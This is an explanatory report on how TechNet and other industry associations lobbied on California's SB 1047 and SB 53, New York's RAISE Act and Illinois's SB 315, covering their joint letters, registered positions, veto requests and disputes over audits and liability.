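# TechNet and other industry groups in the fight over state AI bills

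## TechNet and the groups it lobbies alongside

TechNet is a trade association funded by about 100 technology companies, most of them American. It lobbies for them in Washington and in all fifty states, and since 2024 it has lobbied on a series of state AI bills. Some of these bills cover frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Several laws define them as companies that train a model using more than 10^26 operations.

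Five other industry groups repeatedly lobby on the same bills as TechNet: the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), Chamber of Progress, NetChoice, BSA | The Software Alliance, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). They share members with TechNet and often take the same side, so it is hard to tell whether they coordinate or whether companies with similar interests reach the same position independently. Since 2025, Leading the Future, a network of political committees, has pursued the industry's aims on AI law through elections.

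The dispute involves four frontier safety bills. California's SB 1047 (2024) would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. California's SB 53 (2025), now in force, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties with a shorter deadline for incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 (2026) adds a yearly third-party audit of whether a developer follows its safety framework and the law.

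### TechNet

John Chambers, who then ran the network-equipment maker Cisco, and the venture capitalist John Doerr founded TechNet in 1997. In 2019, TechNet described its purpose as bringing the priorities of innovative companies into state and federal policy. Linda Moore is its president and chief executive. Mamoon Hamid, a partner at Doerr's firm, Kleiner Perkins, chairs its executive council, and TechNet's news page dates his appointment June 30, 2026. TechNet lists ten council members, including senior executives of Google, Amazon, Intuit, Nasdaq, Etsy and Box, but nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic.

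Anthropic and OpenAI both belong to TechNet. The association announced Anthropic's membership on June 6, 2024, along with that of the payments company Block, the pet-care marketplace Rover and the venture fund SV Angel. OpenAI joined earlier. The exact date is unclear, but the available evidence places it between late July 2023 and the end of April 2024. TechNet's announcement of OpenAI and three other companies refers to a publicity campaign that began in July 2023. That announcement comes before Anthropic's in TechNet's *Member Announcements* and does not appear among the association's news items for May 2024. Both companies were therefore paying members in the summer of 2024, while California's legislature was still debating SB 1047.

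In 2019, TechNet's standard description of its members' fields included e-commerce, the gig economy, advanced energy, cybersecurity and finance, but not AI. TechNet's *Our Story* now lists AI second, after information technology. Axios' *TechNet's new members include chips, AI companies* (2024) reported that the model developer Cohere, the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs and the chipmaker TSMC had joined, and that companies want such groups for support and to fight off bills they dislike.

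TechNet promotes its state programme more than any other member benefit. According to TechNet's *Benefits of Membership*, eight regional executive directors and a deputy run the programme from cities that include Sacramento, Chicago, Boston and Austin, with contract lobbyists in many of the states that matter most to members. Members get a weekly report on bills, lobby days in state capitals and an annual conference with legislators. In 2025 the team worked on 808 bills and, by its own count, prevailed on 87 percent of them. That percentage is weak evidence of influence, because TechNet does not define "prevailing" and most bills in any legislature die without a final vote, so a group that mostly opposes bills will win most of the time just by waiting. Tech Oversight's *Big Tech opposition to KOSA* (2024), a dossier from an advocacy group that campaigns against the large platforms, reproduces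 a 2021 TechNet description that includes an office in Albany, New York's capital, but the current list of offices has none there.

TechNet's requests to states on AI are fairly stable. *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Artificial Intelligence*, its October 2025 slide deck for New Mexico legislators, lists the association's principles for that year: states should pass a comprehensive privacy law before any AI law, use existing legal powers before creating new ones, and restrict only specific uses with a clearly demonstrated risk of unacceptable harm. These principles help explain why TechNet ended up neutral on Texas's HB 149, which mostly prohibits a list of intentional misuses. Frontier safety bills fit the principles poorly because they put duties on the developer of a general-purpose model over harms that have mostly not happened yet.

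TechNet was trying to influence public opinion before most of these bills existed. In July 2023 it announced "AI for America", a $25 million campaign of advertising, events and coalition-building. Moore complained to Axios that "too much of the conversation recently has been focused on hypotheticals", and Axios interpreted the campaign as a way to head off onerous legislation. The first television and digital advertisements followed later that year. TechNet described them as a six-figure purchase, at first only in the Washington market. The opening spot, "What If", was about problems that TechNet said AI is helping to solve.

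TechNet said that it was funding the $25 million campaign itself. Association Insight's *TechNet*, a profile in a commercial directory, puts the association's total revenue for 2024 at about $15.8 million, so the campaign figure is more than one and a half times that year's revenue. If the full amount was ever spent, the campaign must have been meant to run for several years or to draw on reserves or special contributions.

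### The five other associations

Unlike the other groups, CalChamber is not a technology group. Thousands of California employers of every kind pay it dues, and it also sells them employment-law guidance and training. It claims to represent the state's business community as a whole rather than a party or an industry. For years its best-known tool was the "job killer" label, which it attached to the bills it most wanted to stop. It also organises coalition letters, in which several organisations sign a single text about a bill and send it to lawmakers or a governor. Legislators can see from CalChamber's signature that employers outside the technology industry object too.

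Large technology companies fund Chamber of Progress, which describes itself as centre-left. Tech Oversight's *Amazon's DC Influence Operation* (2023) names Amazon, Facebook and Google among the group's founders. In its letters, Chamber of Progress writes of an inclusive country in which everyone benefits from technological leaps, language aimed at Democratic legislatures such as California's. It works mainly through letters under its own name and amicus briefs, which are arguments that outside parties submit in court cases.

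NetChoice comes from the other side of politics. Its *About Us* page gives its mission as making the internet safe for free enterprise and free expression, and lists limited government among its principles. Its funders are online businesses, including Meta, YouTube and Etsy. Its signature tactic is the lawsuit, and it has sued Maine, Maryland, Florida, Texas and other states over internet laws. In 2023, by its own count, it was the plaintiff in six ongoing lawsuits and filed testimony 73 times. It has also promoted model laws, including through a 30-state campaign on access to dead users' accounts, and has won an award from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative body that drafts model bills for state legislators.

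BSA represents companies that sell software to other businesses. Semafor's *OpenAI to join Washington lobbying group BSA The Software Alliance* lists Microsoft, Oracle, Salesforce, Zoom and Cohere as members, and describes the group as advocating federal rules in response to the hundreds of proposals in state legislatures. Victoria Espinel, BSA's chief executive, says it works for policies that build trust in AI and promote its adoption. This message is milder than NetChoice's and suits members whose customers want assurance about the software they buy. BSA relies on letters and detailed comments on bill text, and rarely on litigation.

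CCIA, founded in 1972, is the oldest of the four technology groups. It says it stands for open markets, open systems and open networks, and is neither left nor right. Communications and technology companies fund it, and CCIA's *Board of Directors & Executives* lists seats for Amazon, Apple, Google and the satellite company EchoStar. It has a litigation centre, a research centre and a state policy centre. It usually submits written comments and testimony, and it also backs up its positions in court. It keeps a map of state AI legislation as well. According to CCIA's *State Legislation*, virtually every state had at least one bill to regulate AI in 2025.

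### Shared members

The table covers TechNet and the four technology groups. It leaves out CalChamber, whose membership is too broad for an overlap to mean much. The dates are those of the records, which run from 2023 to 2026. The records are TechNet's and CCIA's own member lists, press reports, Tech Oversight's account of Chamber of Progress, and CCIA's *FTC v. Amazon Brief Amici Curiae* (2023), in which NetChoice named some of its members. An empty cell does not prove that a company wasn't a member.

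| Company | TechNet | Chamber of Progress | NetChoice | CCIA | BSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Executive council, 2026 | Founder | YouTube, 2023 | Board | |
| Amazon | Executive council, 2026 | Founder | | Board | |
| Meta | Member, 2023 | Founder, as Facebook | Member, 2023 | | |
| Apple | Member, 2023 | | | Board | |
| Etsy | Executive council, 2026 | | Member, 2023 | | |
| OpenAI | Joined by April 2024 | | | | Joined July 2024 |
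| Cohere | Joined October 2024 | | | | Member, 2024 |

Google pays into at least four groups, including one that courts Democrats and one that advocates limited government. If all four oppose a bill, a legislator hears from four organisations, but their objections are not independent evidence of what the industry thinks. The AI developers OpenAI and Cohere appear in a different combination of groups, TechNet and BSA. TechNet is therefore the group to which consumer platforms and model developers both belong, and probably the one where they have the most to disagree about.

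These groups were used to working together before the AI bills. In December 2023 TechNet signed a brief led by Chamber of Progress (2023) that supported NetChoice's Supreme Court cases against Florida and Texas over content moderation. CCIA was NetChoice's co-plaintiff in those cases. NetChoice and TechNet later sued the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau together over its plan to supervise digital payment companies.

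Membership lists don't show which members decided a group's positions. Tech Oversight quotes *Wired*'s description of TechNet as a "political shield" for its members, meaning that a company can fight a bill through the association and keep its own name off the letter. That is plausible, and a good reason not to treat a company's silence as neutrality. But Tech Oversight also reports that Amazon supported nearly 600 groups in 2022, including TechNet, which it paid at least $10,000. A company that funds so many groups may not closely follow what any one of them writes about a particular bill.

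### How an association works on a state bill

Association staff start by tracking new bills and telling members which ones affect them, then settle on a position. TechNet calls its positions "member-endorsed", which doesn't necessarily mean that every member agrees.

The first public step is usually a letter to the committee that will hear the bill. On March 11, 2024, for example, Chamber of Progress (2024) sent a three-page letter about SB 1047 to Thomas Umberg, chair of the California Senate's Judiciary Committee. The group objected that the bill regulates developers rather than the people who misuse their models, praised a plan for a public computing cluster, and opposed the bill outright without listing amendments. Testimony at the hearing serves the same purpose and can be more flexible. When NetChoice (2026) opposed Connecticut's SB 5 in March 2026, it recommended that legislators pass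 the educational parts as a separate bill.

In California, sending a letter also registers a group's position. Committee staff write an analysis of each bill before its hearing and list the organisations for and against it at the end. The most useful entry for a negotiator is "oppose unless amended", which means the group opposes the bill as written but would drop its opposition if the author made specific changes. Groups can revise their positions as the text changes, so a register from April may not reflect an association's position in August. Illinois has a quicker method, the witness slip, an online form on which anyone can register support for or opposition to a bill before a committee hearing.

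When a bill passes committee and reaches the full chamber, associations send every member a floor alert just before the vote. This short letter, often a single page, states how the group wants them to vote. Most members didn't attend the hearings, so the alert has only one or two arguments and, if possible, a long list of signatories.

If both chambers pass the bill, the last chance to keep it from becoming law is a veto request, a letter asking the governor to reject it. The governor answers to a statewide electorate, and the arguments tend to shift from the drafting of particular clauses to jobs, investment and the state's reputation. If the governor signs the bill, opponents can still challenge it in court, where NetChoice and CCIA have an advantage over groups that mainly write letters.

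### How a super PAC differs

TechNet is a business league under section 501(c)(6) of the federal tax code. It may lobby without limit in its members' common interest, and it may spend some money on elections as long as politics does not become its main purpose. It must report its lobbying but does not have to publish what each member pays. A trade association may also run an ordinary political action committee (PAC), which collects voluntary contributions within legal limits and can give limited sums to candidates. TechNet has federal and state PACs and uses them for fundraising events and for candidates it favours.

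A super PAC may raise unlimited sums from individuals and companies and spend without limit on elections, but it may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Super PACs date from 2010, when federal courts struck down limits on political spending made independently of candidates. Federal super PACs must report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission, and committees that spend on state races generally report to state regulators.

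Trade associations and super PACs use very different methods. An association's lobbyist needs a working relationship with whoever holds the seat, including legislators who vote against the association's position, because there will be another bill next year. A super PAC can spend millions of dollars on advertisements to keep one of those legislators out of office, and the advertisements need not mention AI. Their public records also differ. A super PAC's campaign finance filings name donors and amounts, which trade associations mostly keep private, but the filings don't list requested amendments. Readers have to infer what donors want in a bill from the candidates they back and the public statements of the super PAC's staff.

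## California: joint letters and registered positions on SB 1047 and SB 53

As the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) described it, the March 20, 2024, version of Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any others likely to perform as well. Before training one, a developer had to decide whether it could rule out a "hazardous capability", such as helping someone to make a weapon of mass destruction or causing $500 million of damage through a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. A developer that could rule this out certified it, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division. Any other developer had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down completely and follow a written safety protocol. The attorney general could seek penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, and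 up to 30 percent for later violations.

### The CalChamber letter

On March 26, 2024, CalChamber policy advocate Ronak Daylami signed a letter opposing SB 1047 outright on behalf of eight groups. They were CalChamber, TechNet, CCIA, the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA), and associations for advertisers, manufacturers, market researchers and businesses that want limits on lawsuits. CCIA (2024) published the letter.

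The groups argued that SB 1047 put developers in a "catch-22" because they had to train a model in order to test it, but could not start training until they had determined that it was safe. This misread the bill. Senate Judiciary Committee staff pointed out that a developer only had to determine whether it could find the model safe, and they expected that most developers could not do so before training. Those developers could still train their models under the bill's safeguards. The bill did forbid training if an unreasonable risk remained, so the groups could fairly have made the narrower complaint that developers had to judge some risks before they had a model to test.

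Amendments on April 30 replaced the safety determination with an optional "limited duty exemption". The coalition, by then ten groups, called this a change of terminology in a May 8 letter published by SIIA (2024). But it dropped the catch-22 passage and explained that a developer without the exemption had to comply with the safeguards, as Senate staff had read the bill all along. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) proposed removing the exemption and adding third-party audits from 2028. By August 23, the coalition acknowledged in the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* that amendments had touched on the perjury penalty and the timing of training.

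The groups had a better case on liability for other people's misuse. In the March text, a capability counted as hazardous even if it appeared only after outside experts had modified the model. The shutdown duty also covered every copy, though developers cannot switch off copies of an open model that other people have downloaded. The June version limited the duty to models that the developer controls. It also treated anyone who used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model (train it further on new data) as the developer of a new covered model, with its own duties.

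That threshold is 30 percent of the computation that made a model "covered." The coalition gave the example of a third party who fine-tunes a model on data about chemical or nuclear weapons. This would probably take far less computation, so the original developer would have kept its duties. The coalition compared the bill to holding the designer of an engine automatically liable for any dangerous car that someone builds around it. "Automatically" is an overstatement, because by August the bill required reasonable care. But the groups sensibly asked whether releasing a model could ever meet that standard if the developer can't rule out misuse.

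The groups made two complaints about model size that are hard to satisfy together. They wrote that nobody could tell which models would count as performing similarly to a model trained with 10^26 operations, and that size is a poor measure of risk because a small model can be more dangerous than a large one. By June the bill no longer had the similar-performance test, and it covered a newly trained model only if the computing power cost more than $100 million. This made the bill clearer and spared most startups, but tied it more closely to size. A test based on what a model can do would track the risk better, but a developer would struggle to apply it before training.

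The groups' last main objection was that the subject belongs to the federal government, which no amendment could have answered. They pointed to President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers of the riskiest models to notify the government and share their safety test results, and to testing guidelines that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, was writing. Waiting for NIST made some sense for technical details, but these federal measures were a weak substitute for a law because NIST's guidelines are voluntary and a president can withdraw an executive order at any time. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

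### Two requests for a veto

Chamber of Progress did not sign the CalChamber letters. In its own letter of March 11, it wrote that SB 1047 forced developers into "speculative fiction about imagined threats". It also argued that the bill would entrench the largest companies, because it treated models built on an existing large model more leniently than new competitors. Senate Judiciary Committee staff replied that AI industry leaders had themselves warned of these threats, and quoted support for the bill from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI.

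On August 28, before the Assembly had voted, a second coalition called on Newsom to veto the bill (Chamber of Progress, *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill*, 2024). Chamber of Progress and NetChoice signed with two think tanks that favour light regulation, R Street and TechFreedom. The other four signatories were the startup advocates Engine, Context Fund, the Bay Area Council and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. In the letter, which NetChoice (2024) published, they called the harms that the bill addressed "entirely theoretical". They also made narrower objections, including that the bill relied on an average market price for cloud computing, although large customers negotiate their own prices, and that CalCompute, the public computing cluster that Chamber of Progress had praised in March, had shrunk to a feasibility study.

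CalChamber's coalition sent its own veto request on September 6, with 14 signatories. TechNet, CCIA and four other original signatories remained, but SIIA and the manufacturers' association did not. The newcomers included the National Venture Capital Association and the chambers of commerce of Los Angeles and San Diego. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) repeated its arguments on liability, shutdown and model size, and the warning about lost tax revenue from the coalition's May letter. It doubted the threats were imminent, but agreed that AI safety rules were "critical" and said the group would support an executive order or a bill the following year.

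Only the Silicon Valley Leadership Group signed both requests. Shared membership does not explain the split, since Google and Amazon help fund TechNet, CCIA and Chamber of Progress. Tone explains it better. Chamber of Progress and its allies told the governor that there was no real problem, while CalChamber's group told him that the bill was the wrong solution. The two groups may have divided the work deliberately, or they may have disagreed about how to persuade him. Chamber of Progress says its corporate partners have no vote or veto over its positions.

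BSA signed neither request. It had written separately to the Senate on April 1 and to the Assembly on June 11, and neither letter used the word "oppose". In April BSA (2024) recommended a bill on high-risk uses of AI instead, such as decisions on jobs, housing and credit, with separate duties for developers and deployers. In June BSA (2024) criticised almost every part of SB 1047 but thanked legislators for changing the shutdown rule for open models. By then its membership list included OpenAI and Cohere, which had not been on the April list. The Senate committee's April register doesn't mention BSA, so it is not a complete list of the bill's critics.

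Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he shared CalChamber's concern about size, writing that a focus on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security and that smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. Like BSA, he faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in high-risk settings. But he disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act.

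This does not show that any of the letters caused the veto. Eight California members of Congress had also asked for a veto, and Nancy Pelosi had publicly criticised the bill. CalChamber's request quotes a warning against over-regulation that Newsom gave at a symposium in Berkeley earlier that year, so he was probably leaning towards a veto before either coalition asked for one.

### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom commissioned three academic and policy leaders to report on how to regulate frontier models, and Wiener based SB 53 on some of their recommendations. The new bill did not require a safety finding before training and had no shutdown requirement. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), which heard the bill on September 11, 2025, called it a "very light-touch approach". The positions registered with the committee show that the industry divided in nearly the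 same way as the year before.

| Group | SB 1047, spring 2024 | SB 1047 veto requests | SB 53, September 11, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechNet | Joint letter, oppose | September 6 | Oppose unless amended |
| CalChamber | Joint letter, oppose | September 6 | Oppose unless amended |
| CCIA | Joint letter, oppose | September 6 | Oppose unless amended |
| Insights Association (market research) | Joint letter, oppose | September 6 | Oppose unless amended |
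| Silicon Valley Leadership Group | Joined the joint letter in May | Both | Oppose |
| Chamber of Progress | Own letter, oppose | August 28 | Oppose |
| BSA | Own letter, no formal position | Neither | Oppose |
| Consumer Technology Association | Not a signatory | Neither | Oppose |
| NetChoice | Not a signatory | August 28 | Not listed |

The four groups registered as "oppose unless amended" had all signed CalChamber's letters from the start, which is decent evidence of a stable working group. The difference in registered positions is weaker evidence that the outright opponents disliked SB 53 more, because committee staff warned that the latest amendments had gone into print only the week before and that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

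BSA is probably one of them. BSA (2025) registered its opposition on August 21, objecting that third-party audits were premature because the field had no agreed standards. It also complained that an incident would be reportable even if a clerical error had briefly given an employee access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The September 5 amendments removed the audits and limited reports of unauthorised access to cases that end in death or injury. BSA may still have opposed the bill after that, but its letter is about an earlier version.

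The Senate's list of positions is different again. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025), which verified positions on September 9, listed TechNet, CalChamber and CCIA simply as opponents. It did not list Chamber of Progress, but it quoted that group's letter as the only argument against the bill. In it, the group objected to a $100 million threshold for computing costs that was not in the September text.

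By September, opponents of SB 53 had already won many concessions. Amendments had cut the top penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed the audits due to start in 2030, the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covers, and whistleblower protection for contractors. Developers also no longer had to publish risk assessments of models that they use internally. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection staff wrote that the bill had become narrower "to address opposition concerns", which is stronger evidence of influence than anything in the SB 1047 record. But they didn't say whose concerns. BSA had objected to audits only two weeks before they were removed, but CalChamber's group had been writing to the legislature since at least July, and others may have lobbied in private.

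CalChamber, TechNet and CCIA thanked legislators for these changes in a joint letter and asked for more. They first addressed the revenue threshold, which limits SB 53's main duties to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, up from $100 million in an earlier version. Committee staff counted this increase as a concession to opponents, but the three groups objected to any such threshold. They wanted coverage to depend on a model's risk instead of its developer's size, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with a powerful model. Newsom's working group had made the same point. Their proposal would have covered more startups, although the same coalition had warned a year earlier that SB 1047 would hurt startups.

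They also asked legislators to state that a developer's duties end when an unaffiliated company substantially modifies the model, which the bill left unclear. This request was a milder version of the liability argument from 2024.

In some of their other requests, the groups overlooked provisions already in the bill. On trade secrets, they called it unnecessary to send the state a summary of internal risk assessments every three months, but the bill let developers propose another reasonable schedule and exempted the summaries from public-records requests. They called the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents inflexible because the facts might not be clear by then, but a developer could file an amended report later. They also wanted at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty, and described the $1 million maximum as a fine for a possible paperwork error. The bill tied the penalty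 to the severity of the violation, although a guaranteed correction period would still have given companies more certainty.

In their whistleblower request, the groups argued that existing California law already protects employees who report illegal conduct, and that a special rule for one industry would cause confusion. The working group had identified a gap in laws of this kind. A company can release a dangerous model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law, and an employee who reports it may have no protection. SB 53 covers that case, but the groups replied that the bill's test, "specific and substantial danger," is too subjective when researchers disagree about what is risky.

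Anthropic, a TechNet member, supported SB 53 under its own name. In its letter to the committee, it shared the associations' preference for federal rules but argued that the development of powerful AI would continue while Washington tried to reach agreement. It praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the technical mandates of SB 1047. It also wrote that the bill would turn practices that leading developers already followed into legal duties, so that competition would not tempt them to cut back on safety. It approved of exempting smaller companies, which was the first feature that TechNet's joint letter attacked. Anthropic was the only frontier developer listed in the Assembly's register, either for or against the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta were not listed, although associations that they fund were.

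None of the joint letter's remaining requests succeeded. Both houses passed the September 5 text, by 59 votes to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate (LegiScan, *CA SB53*), and Newsom signed it. Audits returned to California law in another form a year later, when he signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up state systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

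### Who writes a joint letter

CalChamber's staff probably drafted the SB 1047 letters. Daylami signed them for the whole coalition, and her initials are at the foot of the March and May letters, where offices traditionally record who wrote a letter. The floor alert and the veto request both link to a folder on CalChamber's file server. The coalition probably reused its text, since a sentence from March 2024 about "small but malicious models" reappears almost word for word in the SB 53 letter 18 months later. TechNet or CCIA may still have supplied whole paragraphs.

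Similar wording is poor evidence of coordination between the two coalitions. Chamber of Progress and CalChamber both told legislators that California has 35 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but Chamber of Progress took the figure from an Axios article that anyone could read. The groups did not disclose what they spent on each letter or which member companies asked for it.

CalChamber doesn't always take the lead. On August 18, 2025, CCIA (2025) led a coalition letter against AB 1064, a bill on chatbots for children. According to Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*, CalChamber, TechNet and Chamber of Progress also opposed that bill. On January 9, 2026, TechNet led a letter against SB 300, another chatbot bill. Robert Boykin, its director for California, signed first, followed by Daylami for CalChamber and Aodhan Downey for CCIA. Since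 the three associations take turns leading, they very likely have a standing arrangement to share the work.

SB 300 would amend SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots that had taken effect that month. SB 243 requires operators to take "reasonable measures" to keep a chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026), whereas SB 300 would require them to prevent it. TechNet (2026) argued that legislators should first see how the existing law worked. It added that because SB 243 lets individuals sue, a single failure could make a company liable however careful it had been. The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the opposition referred to several industry groups but named only TechNet.

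The Senate passed the bill 38 to 0 on January 26 despite the letter. An Assembly committee approved it 12 to 1 on July 1 and, according to LegiScan's *CA SB300*, sent it to the Appropriations Committee. It is unclear what happened to the bill after that. In September 2026 Newsom signed a different chatbot bill, SB 1119, which requires parental controls, crisis protocols and outside audits of child safety.

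## New York, Illinois and Colorado: who signed together and who wrote alone

CalChamber represents California employers and has little reason to lobby elsewhere, so the technology associations had to organise themselves in other states. They divided differently there than in California.

### New York

In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a bill by Assemblymember Alex Bores, whose run for Congress Leading the Future later spent money to oppose. According to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025), the bill required companies with the most advanced models, such as OpenAI and Meta, to write safety protocols against worst-case outcomes like the development of deadly weapons. They also had to adopt "reasonable protections" against critical harm, a standard that developers and regulators could easily interpret differently.

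Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December with amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The main duties now fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the California, New York and Illinois laws as versions of one template. The New York Law Journal reported that lobbyists also tried and failed to replace New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports with something closer to California's 15 days, but won softer language that requires developers to report only the more serious acts.

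Most of the associations had opposed the bill together. On May 12, 2025, nine signatories asked legislative leaders to reject it in a letter that the R Street Institute published as *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025). Five of them (Chamber of Progress, NetChoice, Engine, R Street and TechFreedom) had asked Newsom to veto SB 1047 the previous August. CCIA and SIIA, which had signed CalChamber's letters against SB 1047, joined them, as did BSA, which had avoided the word "oppose" in its own SB 1047 letters. The ninth signatory, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, signed as an individual.

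CCIA signed a text that called the bill's benefits speculative and complained of liability for "theoretical harms", much the same tone that Chamber of Progress and its allies had taken with Newsom. This suggests that in California, CCIA probably joined CalChamber's coalition more because of who was collecting signatures than because of a disagreement about how to argue.

The signatories' main complaint was again that developers would be held responsible for other people's misuse. They compared this to blaming a car manufacturer for every accident. The comparison only partly supports their case, because car manufacturers must meet safety standards before they sell a car. Their objection to the penalties was fairer, since the May version based them on a company's spending on computing and its number of staff, neither of which measures the harm done. They also asked why the bill exempted EmpireAI,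 a state-backed university project, if AI models were dangerous. But legislators could consistently exempt a public research project and still worry about the largest commercial models.

The letter also criticized a requirement for an annual independent audit. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says the legislature passed this requirement and negotiators then removed it under heavy industry influence. It may have been removed earlier, since neither CCIA nor NetChoice mentioned an audit when they asked Hochul for a veto in June. NetChoice yet made an audit requirement its main target in Illinois a year later.

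CCIA and NetChoice sent those veto requests separately, although both are dated June 17. CCIA (2025) concentrated on open models. It argued that the bill would remove the legal protections developers use to limit their responsibility for what others do with a model, and that developers who publish their models can't oversee every user.

Writing for NetChoice, Hedger (2025) made similar arguments about liability in *New York Senate Bill S6953B* and added a constitutional one. He argued that the bill compelled speech, contrary to the First Amendment, by requiring developers to describe how they would reduce the risk of critical harm. He relied on *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), in which a federal appeals court found that a California law compelled speech by making businesses give opinions on the potential harms of their websites. That precedent doesn't bind courts in New York, which is in a different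 federal circuit. A developer's description of its own test procedures is also closer to a factual disclosure than to an opinion. Still, SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 also require developers to publish safety frameworks, so if the argument succeeded against one of these three laws, it would threaten the other two.

TechNet did not sign the May letter and does not seem to have published a position on the RAISE Act, so it is unclear whether it took one. State lobbying filings could show whether it worked on the bill. In June, Tech:NYC (2025), a separate group for New York's technology companies, warned that the RAISE Act and other bills would squander the state's lead in AI. In December, it welcomed the signed version because the law largely matched California's. American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups, thanked Hochul for her amendments in its *AIN Statement on RAISE Act* but still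 objected to a growing patchwork of state laws.

### Illinois

In Illinois, the associations fought mostly over one clause. Senator Mary Edly-Allen announced SB 315 on May 13, 2026, and the Senate passed it 52 to 5. Schweikert (2026) reported in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* that industry lobbyists had themselves urged legislators to follow California and New York to create a de facto national standard.

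Section 10(d) of the Illinois law goes further than the laws in California and New York. From January 1, 2028, a developer with more than $500 million in revenue must hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The argument for the audit is that California and New York make developers publish safety frameworks but, as the law firm Akerman pointed out, neither has a clear way to check that developers follow them.

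NetChoice, CCIA and Chamber of Progress all objected that nobody was ready to carry out the audits in Illinois SB 315. In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Bos (2026) told a House committee on NetChoice's behalf that companies would have to hire "non-existent auditors to perform undefined audits against non-existent standards". She asked legislators to remove the audit or at least commission a study first. On June 2 she asked Governor JB Pritzker to veto the bill or, failing that, to strike only section 10(d) with an amendatory veto. Three days later, Megan Stokes requested a veto too, in CCIA's *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026). She recommended following Virginia and Connecticut, where the state would first find out whether independent verification of AI systems is feasible.

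NetChoice and CCIA signed nothing together in Illinois, but they shared text. Both wrote that "no credible or standardized ecosystem" exists for these audits. Both then listed certification standards, licensing structures and oversight mechanisms as missing, in the same order and almost the same words. NetChoice's version is ten days older. CCIA may have copied it, or both groups may have worked from somebody else's draft, such as one from a company that belongs to both. This is better evidence of coordination than the statistic that CalChamber and Chamber of Progress both used in California, because that statistic had an obvious public source.

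TechNet's representative, Ninia Linero, made the same objection in person on May 20, telling a committee that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. The testimony that Schweikert reported establishes only that TechNet objected to the audit. Some accounts count it among the bill's opponents, but no witness slip marked "opponent" has surfaced to prove a formal position.

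Linero spoke after amendments meant to address this concern. They clarified who may carry out an audit, what it should include and how the auditor must protect proprietary information, and they gave developers until 2028. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network was not satisfied either. He called the audit an expensive requirement for startups that may not have a single lawyer. Startups rarely have $500 million in revenue, though Kudon argued that this would become less unusual as the industry grew. His stronger complaint was that lobbyists had set out to have three states follow the same framework in the first year, and Illinois was departing from it.

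The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, which supported the bill, replied that auditors and developers had until 2028 to prepare and that the law itself would create demand for auditing standards. This is plausible, but somebody still has to write the standards. The centre suggested that the Illinois Emergency Management Agency help with non-binding guidance. California's new systems for certifying AI evaluators and registering auditors may supply part of what is missing.

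The centre's second reply was that the audit is modest, because the auditor only checks whether a developer follows its own published framework. If so, Bos was wrong that the law gives auditors nothing to assess. But CCIA described the audit as covering all the bill's requirements. In her committee testimony, Bos pointed out that one of these was a ban on deploying a model that poses "unreasonable catastrophic risk", and asked whether a 0.1 percent chance would be reasonable. An auditor can fairly easily check whether a company ran the tests it promised. It is much harder to judge whether the remaining risk is reasonable, and Linero's worry about subjective judgments was justified on that point. Vague frameworks are also a problem. The centre gave the example of a company that writes that it "may" seek outside expert input, which no auditor could find the company had failed to follow.

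Pritzker signed the bill on July 6 with the audit intact.

### OpenAI and Anthropic against their own association

TechNet criticised the most distinctive part of SB 315, though OpenAI and Anthropic, the two best-known AI developers among its members, both testified for the bill. Recommendations from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the state's emergency agency and the nonprofit Secure AI shaped the amendments. In WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*, Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez said the bill would help set a baseline "that every leading AI developer is expected to meet".

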